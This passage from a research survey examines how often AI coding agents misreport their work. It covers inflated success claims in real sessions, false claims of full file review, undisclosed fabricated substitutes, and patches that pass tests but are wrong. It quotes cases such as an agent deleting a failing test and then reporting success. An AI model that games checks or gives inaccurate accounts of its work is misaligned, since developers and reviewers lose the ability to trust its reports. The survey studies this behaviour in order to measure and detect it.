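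Inaccurate self-reporting occurred in 22.58% of these episodes, or about 3,600. This is a share of complaints, not of sessions. The 3,600 episodes came from at most 18% of the sessions studied, a limit that assumes each came from a different session. But Tang and colleagues could not count false reports that developers missed or corrected without telling the agent.

Complaints of all kinds became less frequent per turn over time, but the share that were about inaccurate reports rose. This rise was not statistically significant when the researchers looked separately at agents in code editors and agents on the command line, so it does not clearly show that agents are getting better at coding but not at reporting. Command-line sessions had a higher share of these complaints and became more common in the later months, which could explain part of the overall rise.

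Severe cases are much rarer. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, written for the research organisation Transluce, Zhang (2026) reports that a judge model found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own work. Overselling meant that an agent gave the user a more favourable picture of its success than the evidence supported. A case counted as severe if the behaviour was blatant and persistent, if there was evidence of malicious intent, or if the consequences were serious, as when unreviewed code reached production.

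In one example, an agent had to convert a set of integration tests, which check that parts of a program work together. It removed a failing test and then reported "Integration Tests Converted" with a tick. The agent mentioned the removal in its reasoning just before the report, but not in its claim of success.

Zhang designed the procedure to avoid false alarms among the severe cases, so it probably missed some. The same method produced both rates, which suggests that the gap comes from the sessions. Transluce's staff may have set different tasks, used different models or supervised them more closely, but the data aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

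### When pull request descriptions don't match the code

Researchers who have only a pull request can compare its description with the diff, even without a log of the session. Gong and colleagues did this for 23,247 pull requests by five agents and found a serious mismatch in 406 of them, or 1.7%. The rate was 8.7% for GitHub Copilot and 0.4% for Devin. They calculated a score between 0 and 1 for each pull request:

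score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

The scope term compares the length of the description with the amount of code changed. The file-type term checks, for example, whether a pull request that mentions tests changes any test files. The last term compares the wording with the type of task, such as a bug fix or a new feature. A score below 0.61 counted as a serious mismatch.

This method can find a description of test changes that never happened, but it can't tell whether the code works as described. The report on parse_duration would probably pass, because it is a short description of a small bug fix. On 600 hand-labelled pull requests, the score found only 55% of the serious mismatches, and about a quarter of the pull requests it flagged were false alarms. The researchers counted descriptions that only partly matched the code as acceptable.

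Projects accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with a serious mismatch, compared with 80.0% of the others. Reviewers may have noticed the mismatches, but some of these pull requests may have been unfinished, and reviewers would have had reason to reject those however well the agent had described them. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty diffs and stock phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". More than half of the mismatched pull requests came from Copilot, and projects accepted only 3.4% of those.

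*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) reports a more favourable result. The researchers used language models to convert each pull request's description and diff into two lists of numbers representing their meaning, then measured how similar the lists were. On one measure, average similarity was 0.94 for 24,014 merged pull requests by agents and 0.93 for those by people. On the other, it was 0.83 for agents and 0.78 for people.

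High similarity between a description and a diff shows that they are about the same subject, not that the description is true. "Added a check for empty input" and "removed the check for empty input" are about the same subject, but at most one of them can correctly describe a given change. When Gong and colleagues tried a similar method with another model, it flagged 60% of all pull requests as mismatched, and only about 8% of its flags were correct on the hand-labelled set. Ogenrwot and Businge also studied only merged pull requests, which excluded the group where Gong and colleagues found most of the mismatches. Their result is good evidence that agents usually describe the right part of the code, but not that reviewers can rely on those descriptions.

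### Why the figures differ so much

| Source | What the researchers counted | Who or what judged it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Reports with at least one false or unsupported claim | Two authors | 37.24% of 435 reports |
| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | Unsupported claims | Fixed rules and a judge model that failed its validation | 35.3% of claims |
| Tang and colleagues | Developer complaints that involved inaccurate reporting | GPT-5.4 | 22.58% of 16,118 episodes |
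| Zhang | Public sessions with severe overselling | Judge model | 1.8% of 4,788 sessions |
| Gong and colleagues | Pull requests with a serious mismatch | Formula | 1.7% of 23,247 pull requests |
| Zhang | Transluce's own sessions with severe overselling | Judge model | 0.1% of 3,627 sessions |

The error rate depends heavily on whether an auditor counts claims or whole reports. If each claim in a six-claim report independently has an 8% chance of being wrong, about 39% of reports (1 − 0.92⁶) will contain at least one error. This calculation doesn't directly apply to Yang and colleagues' sample, because many of the errors there occurred together in the same reports.

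The threshold for counting a problem matters just as much. Yang and colleagues counted a report as inaccurate if it gave the wrong number of to-do files, while Zhang's 1.8% covers only severe cases. The two figures are compatible and, taken at face value, suggest that most inaccurate reports in SWE-chat involve ordinary overstatement and only a small minority are severe. The higher figure is a better guide to how often a reviewer will need to correct a report, and the lower one to how often a report conceals something serious.

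The choice of judge can also change the result. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's judge accepted nearly twice as many claims as their human coder did. Tang and colleagues relied on developers to notice problems, so their method would miss false claims that the developers believed.

These studies confirm one another less than independent studies would, because several share data. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, Yang and colleagues, Zhang, and Tang and colleagues all used SWE-chat, although the last two added other sessions. An unusual group of developers in SWE-chat could therefore affect several of the results in the same way. Yang and colleagues also took the cases for their four categories from Tang and colleagues' labels. Both studies of pull requests used AIDev, a dataset of agents' contributions to GitHub projects.

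The collection has also changed as it has grown. Tang and colleagues report that 44% of agent-written code survived into commits in the early analysis; the newer figure is 59%. Rates of inaccurate reporting may have changed as well, so a team that wants to know its own rate would do better to check a random sample of its own sessions.

### What a log can't settle

About a third of the claims that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich extracted were about outcomes, such as "the bug is fixed". A log can show whether the agent checked the outcome, but agents often didn't. In *Soei* (2026), a paper on recording evidence of what coding agents do, 25.1% of 893 code-editing episodes ended without a check after the last edit. Agents also marked 322 to-do items as completed after editing code, 57.8% of them without a check between the edit and the completion mark.

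Those rates depend on what counts as a check. An earlier version of the classifier labelled 42.1% of episodes unchecked. A human audit agreed with the final version on 25 of 30 episodes it had labelled unchecked. Formal tests made up 4.5% of the checks. Agents more often ran the program or looked at its interface, so an auditor who searches a log only for test commands will miss most of the checks.

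Someone has to run the code to find out whether an unchecked fix works. That isn't always possible later, because the log may not preserve the files, settings and outside services the program needed. Yang and colleagues left 56 of their original 395 disputed claims out of the four categories because they could not establish the state of the work from the records.

Even a complete log of tool calls can omit some of their effects. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found reports with claims such as "modified 39 files" where the log contained only a few edits and a commit. One command can change many files, so a few logged edits don't prove the claim false. An auditor would need the diff to count the changed files.

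A log also can't establish intent. If an agent reports a push that never happened, the tool calls could be identical whether it misread another command's output, lost part of the session when it was summarized, or had learned to make its reports look complete. In Transluce's example of the deleted test, the agent's reasoning shows that it had information about the deletion when it wrote the report. This makes an innocent oversight less likely, but it doesn't explain why the agent left the deletion out.

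False claims are easier to measure in tasks where the log shows whether they are true. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used tasks of this kind, in which an agent's claim to have read every file could be checked against the files it had opened.

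## Agents' reports compared with their logs in controlled tasks

In a controlled task, researchers choose the work, give every agent the same files and the same request, and know the right answer beforehand. They can also measure how often agents leave work unfinished separately from how often agents admit it. Researchers who study real sessions are limited to what developers asked for, and they sometimes can't tell afterwards what state the project was in.

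### Five file reviews

For *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Nolan Smyth and colleagues at Tara Research built OverclaimBench, a set of tasks that each require an agent to review a folder of files, write a one-page brief and explain how it scoped the review.

| Task | Files that count | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 |
| Review of an infrastructure configuration | 100 | 1 |
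| Decision on releasing a payments service | 221 | 4 |
| Check of a collection of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 |
| Planning brief from a software team's backlog | 519 | 3 |

Nothing in the folders is broken or missing. The largest folder fills only 76% of the smallest context window among the proprietary models, so those agents had room to read everything. Eight proprietary models ran in their makers' own command-line tools, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Each model did each task 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code reviews. This left 1,140 runs.

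The rule for coverage is lenient. It counts a file as touched if a tool's output included at least one line that appears in no other file, whether the agent opened the file, searched it or had a subagent read it. A search that returns one such line is therefore enough for the whole file to count. In one run that counted as complete, GPT-5.6-sol reported that it had read all 240 proofs, although only 57% of their lines had reached it.

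The planted defects show whether a gap in coverage mattered. In the infrastructure review, for example, one file configures an alarm for a fraud-detection system but switches off the action the alarm should trigger. For each defect, Smyth and colleagues recorded every line an agent would need to see. They also checked that a model given only the relevant files reported the defect, and that it no longer did so after they removed the defect.

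### How agents described incomplete reviews

Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs, or 67.9%. A judge model compared the report from each of these runs with a list of the untouched files. It classified the report as falsely claiming a full review, not mentioning the untouched files or disclosing them. Smyth and colleagues call reports in the first two categories misleading. Agents gave misleading reports in 80.4% of the incomplete runs, or 54.6% of all runs.

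| Model | Incomplete runs | False claim of full review | Gap left out | Gap disclosed | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 36 | 0 | 25 | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 31 | 8 | 21 | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 35 | 5 | 20 | 66.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 39 | 1 | 13 | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 8 | 54 | 20 | 75.6% |
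| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 42 | 5 | 10 | 82.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 48 | 14 | 13 | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 22 | 12 | 6 | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 of 100 | 42 | 15 | 10 | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 of 100 | 28 | 46 | 8 | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 34 | 22 | 3 | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 44 | 31 | 3 | 96.2% |
| All | 774 of 1,140 | 409 | 213 | 152 | 80.4% |

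Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read all of them in full. Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had read all 221 modules of the payments service, "not a sample", but it had seen nothing from 46 of them, including the one that held the only defect it missed. In another run, Opus 5 read 74 proofs closely and told the user, "The 113 unread carried/ proofs are the main gap in what I'm telling you."

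None of these labels depends on the agent's intent. If an agent reports reading a file but no line of it reached the model, the report is wrong. The labels also don't depend on the quality of the brief, since an agent could find every defect and still overclaim.

Smyth and colleagues suspect that training is the cause but did not test this. They note that OpenAI reported reducing its o3 model's false claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models were released later, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were misleading. Training a model to admit that a task is impossible may not teach it to admit that it stopped early on a tedious task.

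### Whether the gaps mattered

Agents that touched every file missed 32.4% of the planted defects. Among agents that skipped files, the rate was 58.2% for those that falsely claimed a full review, 42.0% for those that did not mention the skipped files, and 76.8% for those that disclosed them.

The last figure shows that dishonest reports did not come with the worst reviews. Agents missed defects mainly because they hadn't read the relevant lines. They reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the lines needed to spot it had reached them, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. The false claim does harm afterwards, by leading the user to believe that nobody needs to look at the rest. The ratio of 1.8 pools tasks whose defects varied in how hard they were to find, so part of it may come from the mix of tasks.

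A log also can't show whether a model checked a file, only that the text reached the model. In a separate test, the researchers gave a model one faulty proof and asked for the usual sign-off. In the runs where the model approved the proof, it replaced the faulty step with a correct version when restating it, without mentioning the change. It also wrote that it had checked the argument line by line, which a log can't disprove.

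### The effect of subagents

An obvious remedy for incomplete reading is to divide the files among subagents. Smyth and colleagues tested this in another 1,200 runs with the three Claude and three GPT-5.6 models, requiring subagents in half the runs and forbidding them in the other half.

| Outcome | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
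| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |

The paper stresses the last row and concludes that subagents don't make reports more honest. The total matters more to a user, and misleading reports fell from about 46% of all runs to about 30% because far fewer reviews were incomplete. The reviews that stayed incomplete may have been the harder ones, so the rise in the last row doesn't prove that delegation made any particular agent less candid. But when agents delegate, a user who learns that a review was incomplete has even less reason to expect that the report disclosed it.

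### Objections to the measure

Reading selectively can be good practice. An experienced reviewer of a payments service might reasonably skim a hundred routine files and focus on the code that transfers money. OverclaimBench doesn't penalize an agent for reading selectively if the agent discloses it in its report, and the lenient coverage rule gives credit for searches.

The objection is stronger against the category for reports that omit gaps in the work. In one run, GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" and then listed the parts it had inspected. Every number was right, but the agent had seen nothing from 85 of the files and did not say so. The report would mislead many readers, though some would say it described the work correctly. Anyone who doubts this category can count only explicit false claims, which appeared in 52.8% of incomplete runs and 35.9%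 of all runs.

The prompts may raise even that figure, because agents are asked to review the files and describe the scope of their review, which makes a statement about coverage more likely. An agent that isn't asked about scope may not mention it, leaving no claim to check.

Each model had at most 100 runs, so small differences in the table could easily be due to chance. The 95% interval for the misleading share runs from roughly 46% to 71% for Claude Opus 5 and from 89% to 99% for GPT-5.6-luna, so those two differ on these tasks. It is much less certain that they would differ on other tasks, because there were only five scenarios, which more runs can't make up for. The proprietary models also ran in different harnesses, which may explain some of the differences.

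The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, is probably a smaller problem. The researchers had it label all 774 incomplete runs eight times, and all eight labels matched for 91.1% of them. Most disagreements were over whether a report had claimed full coverage or only failed to mention the gap, which doesn't affect the total number of misleading reports. This consistency doesn't prove that people would choose the same labels, but the task was fairly easy because the judge only had to determine what the report said about the files, not which files the agent had read.

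Judges do much worse without that help. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, asked five judge models whether customer-service agents had completed their tasks. Each judge's score was the chance that it would rate a falsely reported success as more suspect than a real one, so guessing would give 0.5. No judge scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. The judges tended to accept confident closing language as evidence that the work was done.

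### Failed tasks that agents reported as done

Advani mainly studies false success, in which an agent says it has completed a task but the final state of the system shows otherwise. In one example, an airline agent tells a customer that a refund is on its way to their card, but the database has no record of it. Of 9,876 customer-service runs, 1,730 failed, and the agent claimed success in 616 of those (35.6% of failures and 6.2% of all runs). The share of failures in which the agent claimed success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

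The rate also varied by setting. It was 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail, but 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Agents may claim less when someone else can see the outcome, but telecom was the only such setting, and it differed from the others in many other ways.

Advani also examined coding agents that managed simulated apps for email, payments and music. These agents recorded either "success" or "fail" in a database when they finished, so nobody had to interpret their wording. They recorded "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs that had such a record. This figure excludes two agent designs that always recorded success. The models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are now old.

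A false success is not always an overclaim, since an agent can carry out every step it reports and still be wrong about the result, perhaps because it misread the request. On OverclaimBench, the agent's log contains the evidence against its claim. In Advani's data, the log contained such evidence only in some cases, such as when an agent looked up information repeatedly, changed nothing and then recorded success.

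### Tasks made impossible

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 200 tasks that were impossible to complete because of obstacles such as a broken file reader or a document that didn't exist. The right response was to report the problem.

When the file reader was broken, the models failed to report it in 62.5% of cases on average. When the researchers left a readable file with a similar name in the same folder, the models used it without saying so in 53.6% of cases. When the task was to download a document that didn't exist, they created a fake one without saying it was invented in 45.0% of cases. GPT-5 always labelled its substitutes as synthetic.

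The paper calls this behaviour deception, but its definition doesn't require intent. Let Φ be 1 if the evidence shows that the agent achieved the goal *g* and 0 if it doesn't. A case counts when

Φ(report, *g*) > Φ(log, *g*)

which can only mean that the report shows success and the log shows failure.

The wording of the request had a large effect on how often models left failures unreported. Many tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which left little room to mention a problem. Removing this requirement lowered the rate of unreported failures from 87.5% to 47.5% for one DeepSeek model and also lowered it for the other two models tested. Telling the models not to guess and to report anything unusual lowered their rates from 64–83% to 25–50%.

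*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports lower rates and a simpler remedy. Agents whose tools had failed invented a value, or a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response explicitly signalled failure, and adding one sentence that named a failure state cut the rate to about a tenth. This is partly at odds with the results of Guo and colleagues, whose broken tools often did return error messages. The required answer formats may explain some of the difference. In both papers, many false reports seem to depend on prompt details that a developer can change.

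### Smaller coding jobs

Other controlled studies found far fewer false reports. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) gave agents small code repositories, each with a proper solution, a shortcut that looked finished and a hidden check. Parikh used fixed rules to compare what had changed on disk with what the agent said. Fourteen combinations of model and harness ran six scenarios three times each.

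In 12 runs, most combinations never both took the shortcut and reported the job as done. Codex and Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, did so twice. Parikh also checked closing messages against command logs for cases where an agent claimed that tests passed without running any, didn't mention a destructive command it had run, or edited files and then said almost nothing. Gemini CLI did one of these things in five of 18 runs and Claude Code did in two, but most combinations never did.

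Agents differed more when a user insisted on something that the repository's documentation contradicted. Codex went along without mentioning the contradiction in all six of its replies, and Claude Code did so in none of its six. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in three of six replies in Gemini CLI and in all six in another harness, OpenCode, so a model may behave differently in different products.

These samples are tiny. An agent that misreported one run in five would have about a 7% chance of reporting all 12 runs accurately. Still, the results suggest that false reports of finished work are not routine on small, well-defined jobs.

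*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compared agents' reports with hidden test results instead of logs. Four agents changed small web services in three steps, sometimes with a one-page file of coding rules in the repository. The agents reported 209 steps as complete. In 11 of those steps, fewer than half of the hidden tests passed, and all 11 came from Codex working with the rules file.

The file required any request a user might retry to carry an idempotency key, a label that stops the system from carrying out the same request twice. It also required agents to implement exactly what the task specified. The other three agents followed the task, but Codex required the key on requests where the task hadn't mentioned one. The hidden tests never sent a key, so Codex's code failed them.

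Dhuri labels these 11 cases over-claims, but they are not overclaims in the sense used here. As Codex reported, it had run its own tests and they had passed. In each of the four repositories, it had also told the user about the new requirement. Its reports were accurate about its actions but probably wrong about what the user wanted. Only someone who read the task or ran the code could have discovered that. The evidence is also thin, because the 11 cases come from four decisions whose faults carried over into later steps.

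### What a reader can reconstruct

The gap that Xu and colleagues found between agents' reports and the full records persisted when the work succeeded. After 30 repairs that passed hidden tests, a model could answer 57.1% of the questions from the reports, compared with 91.9% from the full records. The reports were worse than the records in 28 of the 30 tasks, even though the agents had been instructed to run tests, report the results and assess the remaining risks.

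In one Django task, the agent wrote two test scripts. One captured the settings passed to a database program, and the other checked the connection with and without a password. In its report, the agent mentioned a test with a fake version of the program but didn't identify the scripts or describe what each one did. A reader would know that the agent had done some testing but not which cases it covered.

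Reading everything displayed in the terminal raised the score across all 37 tasks from 52.0% to 73.6%, but the text was about four times as long. Brevity was only part of the problem, because scores on a subset of the material also rose, from 67.2% to 75.5%, when a model with access to the full record rewrote the reports at roughly the same length.

Most of these results depend on one model, which extracted the facts, wrote the questions and answered them. A separate pipeline built on a DeepSeek model found nearly the same gap between reports and full records, 39.8 percentage points compared with 40.7. The tasks were not a random sample and included too few difficult ones, so the gap could differ on harder tasks.

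### Why the rates differ from those in real sessions

The rates in controlled tasks range from zero for most of Parikh's agents to more than half of all runs on OverclaimBench. Yang and colleagues' field rate, just over 37% of reports, falls within that range. Its closeness to the 35.9% of OverclaimBench runs with an explicit false claim is almost certainly a coincidence, because Yang's team counted any false or unsupported claim about any kind of work, while Smyth's team counted one kind of claim in five demanding tasks.

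How often an agent misleads depends on how often it leaves work incomplete and what it then reports. On OverclaimBench, agents left 67.9% of jobs incomplete and gave misleading reports on 80.4% of those, so 54.6% of all reports were misleading. The researchers' choice of tasks largely determined the rate of incomplete work, and they say they used large, complicated folders partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. If agents left only 10% of jobs incomplete and described them in the same way, about 8% of reports would be misleading. The share of incomplete jobs that agents misreport may also change in ordinary work, where developers watch, interrupt and ask questions.

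The type of error is much more consistent. Overstated success was by far the most common fault in Yang and colleagues' sample of disputed claims. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures described by users, classifies 679 reports, or 10.3%, as cases in which an agent gave a false account of what it had done. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged and reported otherwise, a smaller version of the error in OverclaimBench. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) also lists unsupported claims of completion among the recurring failures of coding agents asked to build other agents.

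Some of this agreement comes from what researchers look for. A benchmark for overclaiming can't detect an agent that did more than it reported, and users seldom complain about such an agent. Still, some agents did part of the work and reported that they had done all of it. This happened on tasks that agents could have finished and on tasks that nobody could, in file reviews and in ordinary development.

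## What running the code shows, and what it misses

The agent reported that parse_duration now parses compound durations correctly. An auditor can check this by calling the function. It returns 5,400 seconds for "1h30m", the string in the only visible test, but it still reads only the first unit of any other compound string. Auditors can expose a fault like this in several ways, which differ in how much a clean result proves.

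### Hidden tests

A hidden test checks the code on an input that the agent couldn't see while it worked. For parse_duration, the auditor might keep this one back:

```python
assert parse_duration("2h15m") == 8100
```

For the input "2h15m", the agent's function should return 7,200 + 900 = 8,100 seconds, but it returns 7,200. This one failure refutes the claim that compound durations work, whereas a pass would have shown only that the function handles "2h15m".

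A hidden test loses some of its value once the agent has used it to revise the code. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on 449 tasks in which one tool wrote patches and another wrote tests for them. Of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches that passed the generated tests, 21.8% failed the withheld ones. After the model revised its work against the generated tests, more patches passed them, but 25.5% of the passing patches failed the withheld tests. For GPT-4o, the share rose from 33.0% to 35.9%. The increases are small, and the patches being compared changed between rounds, but the results are what we would expect if some revisions satisfied the tests without fixing the problem.

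The software that runs the tests has to be reliable too. Wu and colleagues recount that one early experiment on repairing the interpreter for PHP, a programming language, used that same interpreter to help determine whether its tests passed.

### Random inputs and the 3/n rule

A property test checks a general rule on many random inputs. One such rule is that a compound duration should equal the sum of its parts:

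```python
for _ in range(300):
    h, m = random.randint(0, 23), random.randint(1, 59)
    whole = parse_duration(f"{h}h{m}m")
    parts = parse_duration(f"{h}h") + parse_duration(f"{m}m")
    assert whole == parts
```

The loop can draw 24 × 59 = 1,416 different strings, and the agent's function breaks the rule on all of them except "1h30m", so the first draw will almost certainly expose it. The auditor doesn't need to work out the right answer for each string. But a function that returned 0 for everything would also obey the rule, so a few fixed examples are worth keeping too.

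Now suppose that a corrected function passes all 300 draws. If a function fails on a share *p* of the strings that the loop can produce, the chance that it passes *n* independent draws is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is very close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A function that failed on 1% of strings would pass all 300 draws only 4.9% of the time, so after 300 passes the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 passes.

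The rule assumes random draws, so it doesn't apply to ten hand-picked tests. It also covers only inputs like those sampled. This loop never includes seconds, so a function that ignored the "20s" in "1h30m20s" could pass a million draws.

### Comparison with a trusted version

In differential testing, the auditor runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and compares the results. The old parse_duration is a good reference for single units such as "45m", because nobody asked for their handling to change. The agent's version returns the same results for all of them, so the change didn't break that behavior. For compound strings, the auditor needs a different reference, perhaps a parser that the company's billing service has used for years. For "2h15m", the billing parser would return 8,100 seconds, while the agent's function would return 7,200.

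A difference in output doesn't always mean the new code is wrong. The billing parser might also accept "1h 30m", with a space, and return 5,400 where the agent's function returns 3,600, but the user never mentioned spaces. Wu and colleagues cite a study of Java repairs in which generated tests flagged 16 of 257 patches that researchers had labelled correct. Ten of those patches turned out to be wrong, and the other six were false alarms.

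### Testing the tests

Mutation testing checks the test suite rather than the program. A tool adds small faults to the code, one at a time, and reruns the tests after each. If the tests still pass, they can't detect that fault.

The visible test would still pass if the agent's version of parse_duration defined a minute as 61 seconds instead of 60, because the special-case branch returns 5,400 before the function looks up any unit. It would pass even if the rest of the function always returned 0. So the agent's statement that all tests pass is true, but it is evidence only about that branch.

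Deliberately changing code to see whether its tests catch the change is also useful when the code is good. Suppose a parser correctly handles every unit of time. If a minute is changed to 61 seconds, the parser turns "1h30m" into 5,430 instead of 5,400, and the test fails. If each second is changed to count as two, the tests still pass because none of them includes seconds, so the auditor knows to add one that does. Some changes make no difference to what a program does, so no test could catch them. Somebody therefore has to look at the changes the tests missed before blaming the tests.

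### Formal proof

A formal proof can cover every input at once. Someone first writes a specification, for example that for any string of one or more number-and-unit pairs, the function returns the sum of each number times the seconds in its unit. A proof checker then verifies each step of an argument that the code meets it. No such proof exists for the agent's version, since "2h15m" is a counterexample. This version is a better candidate:

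```python
def parse_duration(text):
    pairs = re.findall(r"(\d+)([hms])", text)
    return sum(int(n) * UNITS[u] for n, u in pairs)
```

The proof can use induction. The function is right for a string with one pair, and adding a pair adds exactly that pair's value to the result. But the proof also depends on an accurate description of the programming language. By default, recent versions of Python raise an error when converting a string of more than 4,300 digits to an integer, so a proof that ignored this limit would be wrong about extremely long inputs.

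The specification can leave out something that matters. The original function crashed when given the word "soon", while the new one finds no pairs and returns 0. The proof still holds because the specification covers only well-formed strings, but a timer set to "soon" would now go off immediately.

### Patches that passed and were wrong

Much of the evidence on how often incorrect patches pass tests comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives a problem report and the code from before the developers fixed the problem. A grader then runs tests that the agent hasn't seen, and a patch counts as a solution only if it passes them.

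Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 patches that three agents wrote and SWE-bench's grader passed. The grader had run only the test files that the project's developers changed along with their own fix. When the researchers ran all of each project's test files, 68 patches (7.8%) failed tests that the developers' fix passed.

They then used differential testing, with the developers' fix as the trusted version. A language model compared each patch with the fix and wrote tests that one should pass and the other fail. The researchers ran each test 20 times on both to discard unreliable ones. They found that 260 patches (29.6%) behaved differently from the fix. Running all the developers' tests had missed 215 of these.

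One patch was for SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. With automatic evaluation switched off, SymPy rejected ordinary points because a check wrongly identified their coordinates as imaginary. The developers corrected the check, but the agent's patch skipped it whenever evaluation was off. This removed the error message but also made the library accept points that did have imaginary coordinates. The benchmark's tests did not include any such points.

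Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches and judged 22 wrong and four correct. They couldn't tell whether the other 51 were correct, usually because the problem report didn't specify the right behaviour. In one case, a figure from a plotting library lost its link to the screen when a user saved and reloaded it, and nobody had specified whether it should keep the link.

If the 77 are typical, about 11% of all the passing patches were wrong, and the agents' success rates were a little over six percentage points too high. The 11% figure counts none of the unsettled patches as wrong. If half of them were, the figure would be about 21%.

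### What has changed since

Later researchers strengthened the tests and found more errors. *UTBoost* (2025) overturned 169 passes on SWE-bench Verified by adding tests and repairing the program that read the test results. According to Wu and colleagues, those repairs alone changed 79 outcomes, so some of the errors were not caused by gaps in test coverage.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a form of mutation testing. A language model wrote faulty patches that passed the existing tests, then wrote new tests to catch them. Of 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents, the strengthened tests rejected 2,184, or 19.8%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. In one Django task, the agents' code had to hand a database password to another program that accepts only text. The original test used a text password, and 25 patches passed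 it but failed when the password was a number.

Yu and colleagues read 100 of the rejected patches and classed 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes, which handled the main case and missed others. In 53 of the 500 tasks, a new test was too strict at first because it depended on details of the developers' own fix, and the researchers had to correct it. Without those tasks, there are still 1,683 rejections. The rejection rate was higher than in 2025, but both the agents and the tests were different, so the increase doesn't mean that agents got worse.

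Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reviews 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently and reports serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. One test called a function by a name that appeared nowhere in the problem description, so a valid solution that used another name would fail. Several models could reproduce parts of the developers' fixes from memory, so a pass may partly reflect what a model saw in training.

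OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a harder one, SWE-Bench Pro. It later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating in an audit that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken. Some had tests that an incomplete fix could pass.

An auditor might ask a second model to write better tests, but a pass on those tests should also be interpreted with care. Wu and colleagues describe a benchmark of 619 tasks that measures how well generated tests distinguish good patches from bad ones. The best system's tests failed on the original bug and passed on the developers' fix in 59.3% of tasks. In only 9.2% of tasks, they also classified every other sampled patch correctly, which is a strict standard because one mistake in a large pool counts as failure.

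### Patches that maintainers would not merge

Maintainers want more from a change than correct behaviour. An agent could add 1,416 branches to parse_duration, one for each string that the random test can draw. The code would pass every time, but the file would be hard to maintain.

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for their strictness. The maintainers accepted only 68% of 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, so METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68, which raised a rate of 34% to 50%. With this adjustment, the agents' success rate was about 24 percentage points lower based on the maintainers'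 decisions than based on the tests.

Some patches were rejected over style or a project's conventions, but others broke other code or did not solve the problem. Each agent had one attempt and, unlike a human contributor, could not respond to comments. The reviewers worked without the projects' usual automated checks. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

METR had made a smaller comparison before, with 18 tasks, one model and its own staff as reviewers. The code changes in that comparison averaged over 500 lines, versus 17 in the later one, so the two sets of results are hard to compare.

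Newer models still fall well short of maintainers' standards on harder work. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from Cognition, the company that makes the agent Devin, scores solutions against criteria for merging a change. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. These scores are weighted, and a solution that fails an essential criterion gets zero, so they don't measure the share of patches a maintainer would accept.

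Human review is also a noisy standard. In a study that Wu and colleagues cite, five professional developers judged each of 189 patches, and all five agreed on only 118. A patch may be rejected because the reviewer was unusually strict that day, which is a reason to ask reviewers for the specific fault.

### A dispute about sabotage

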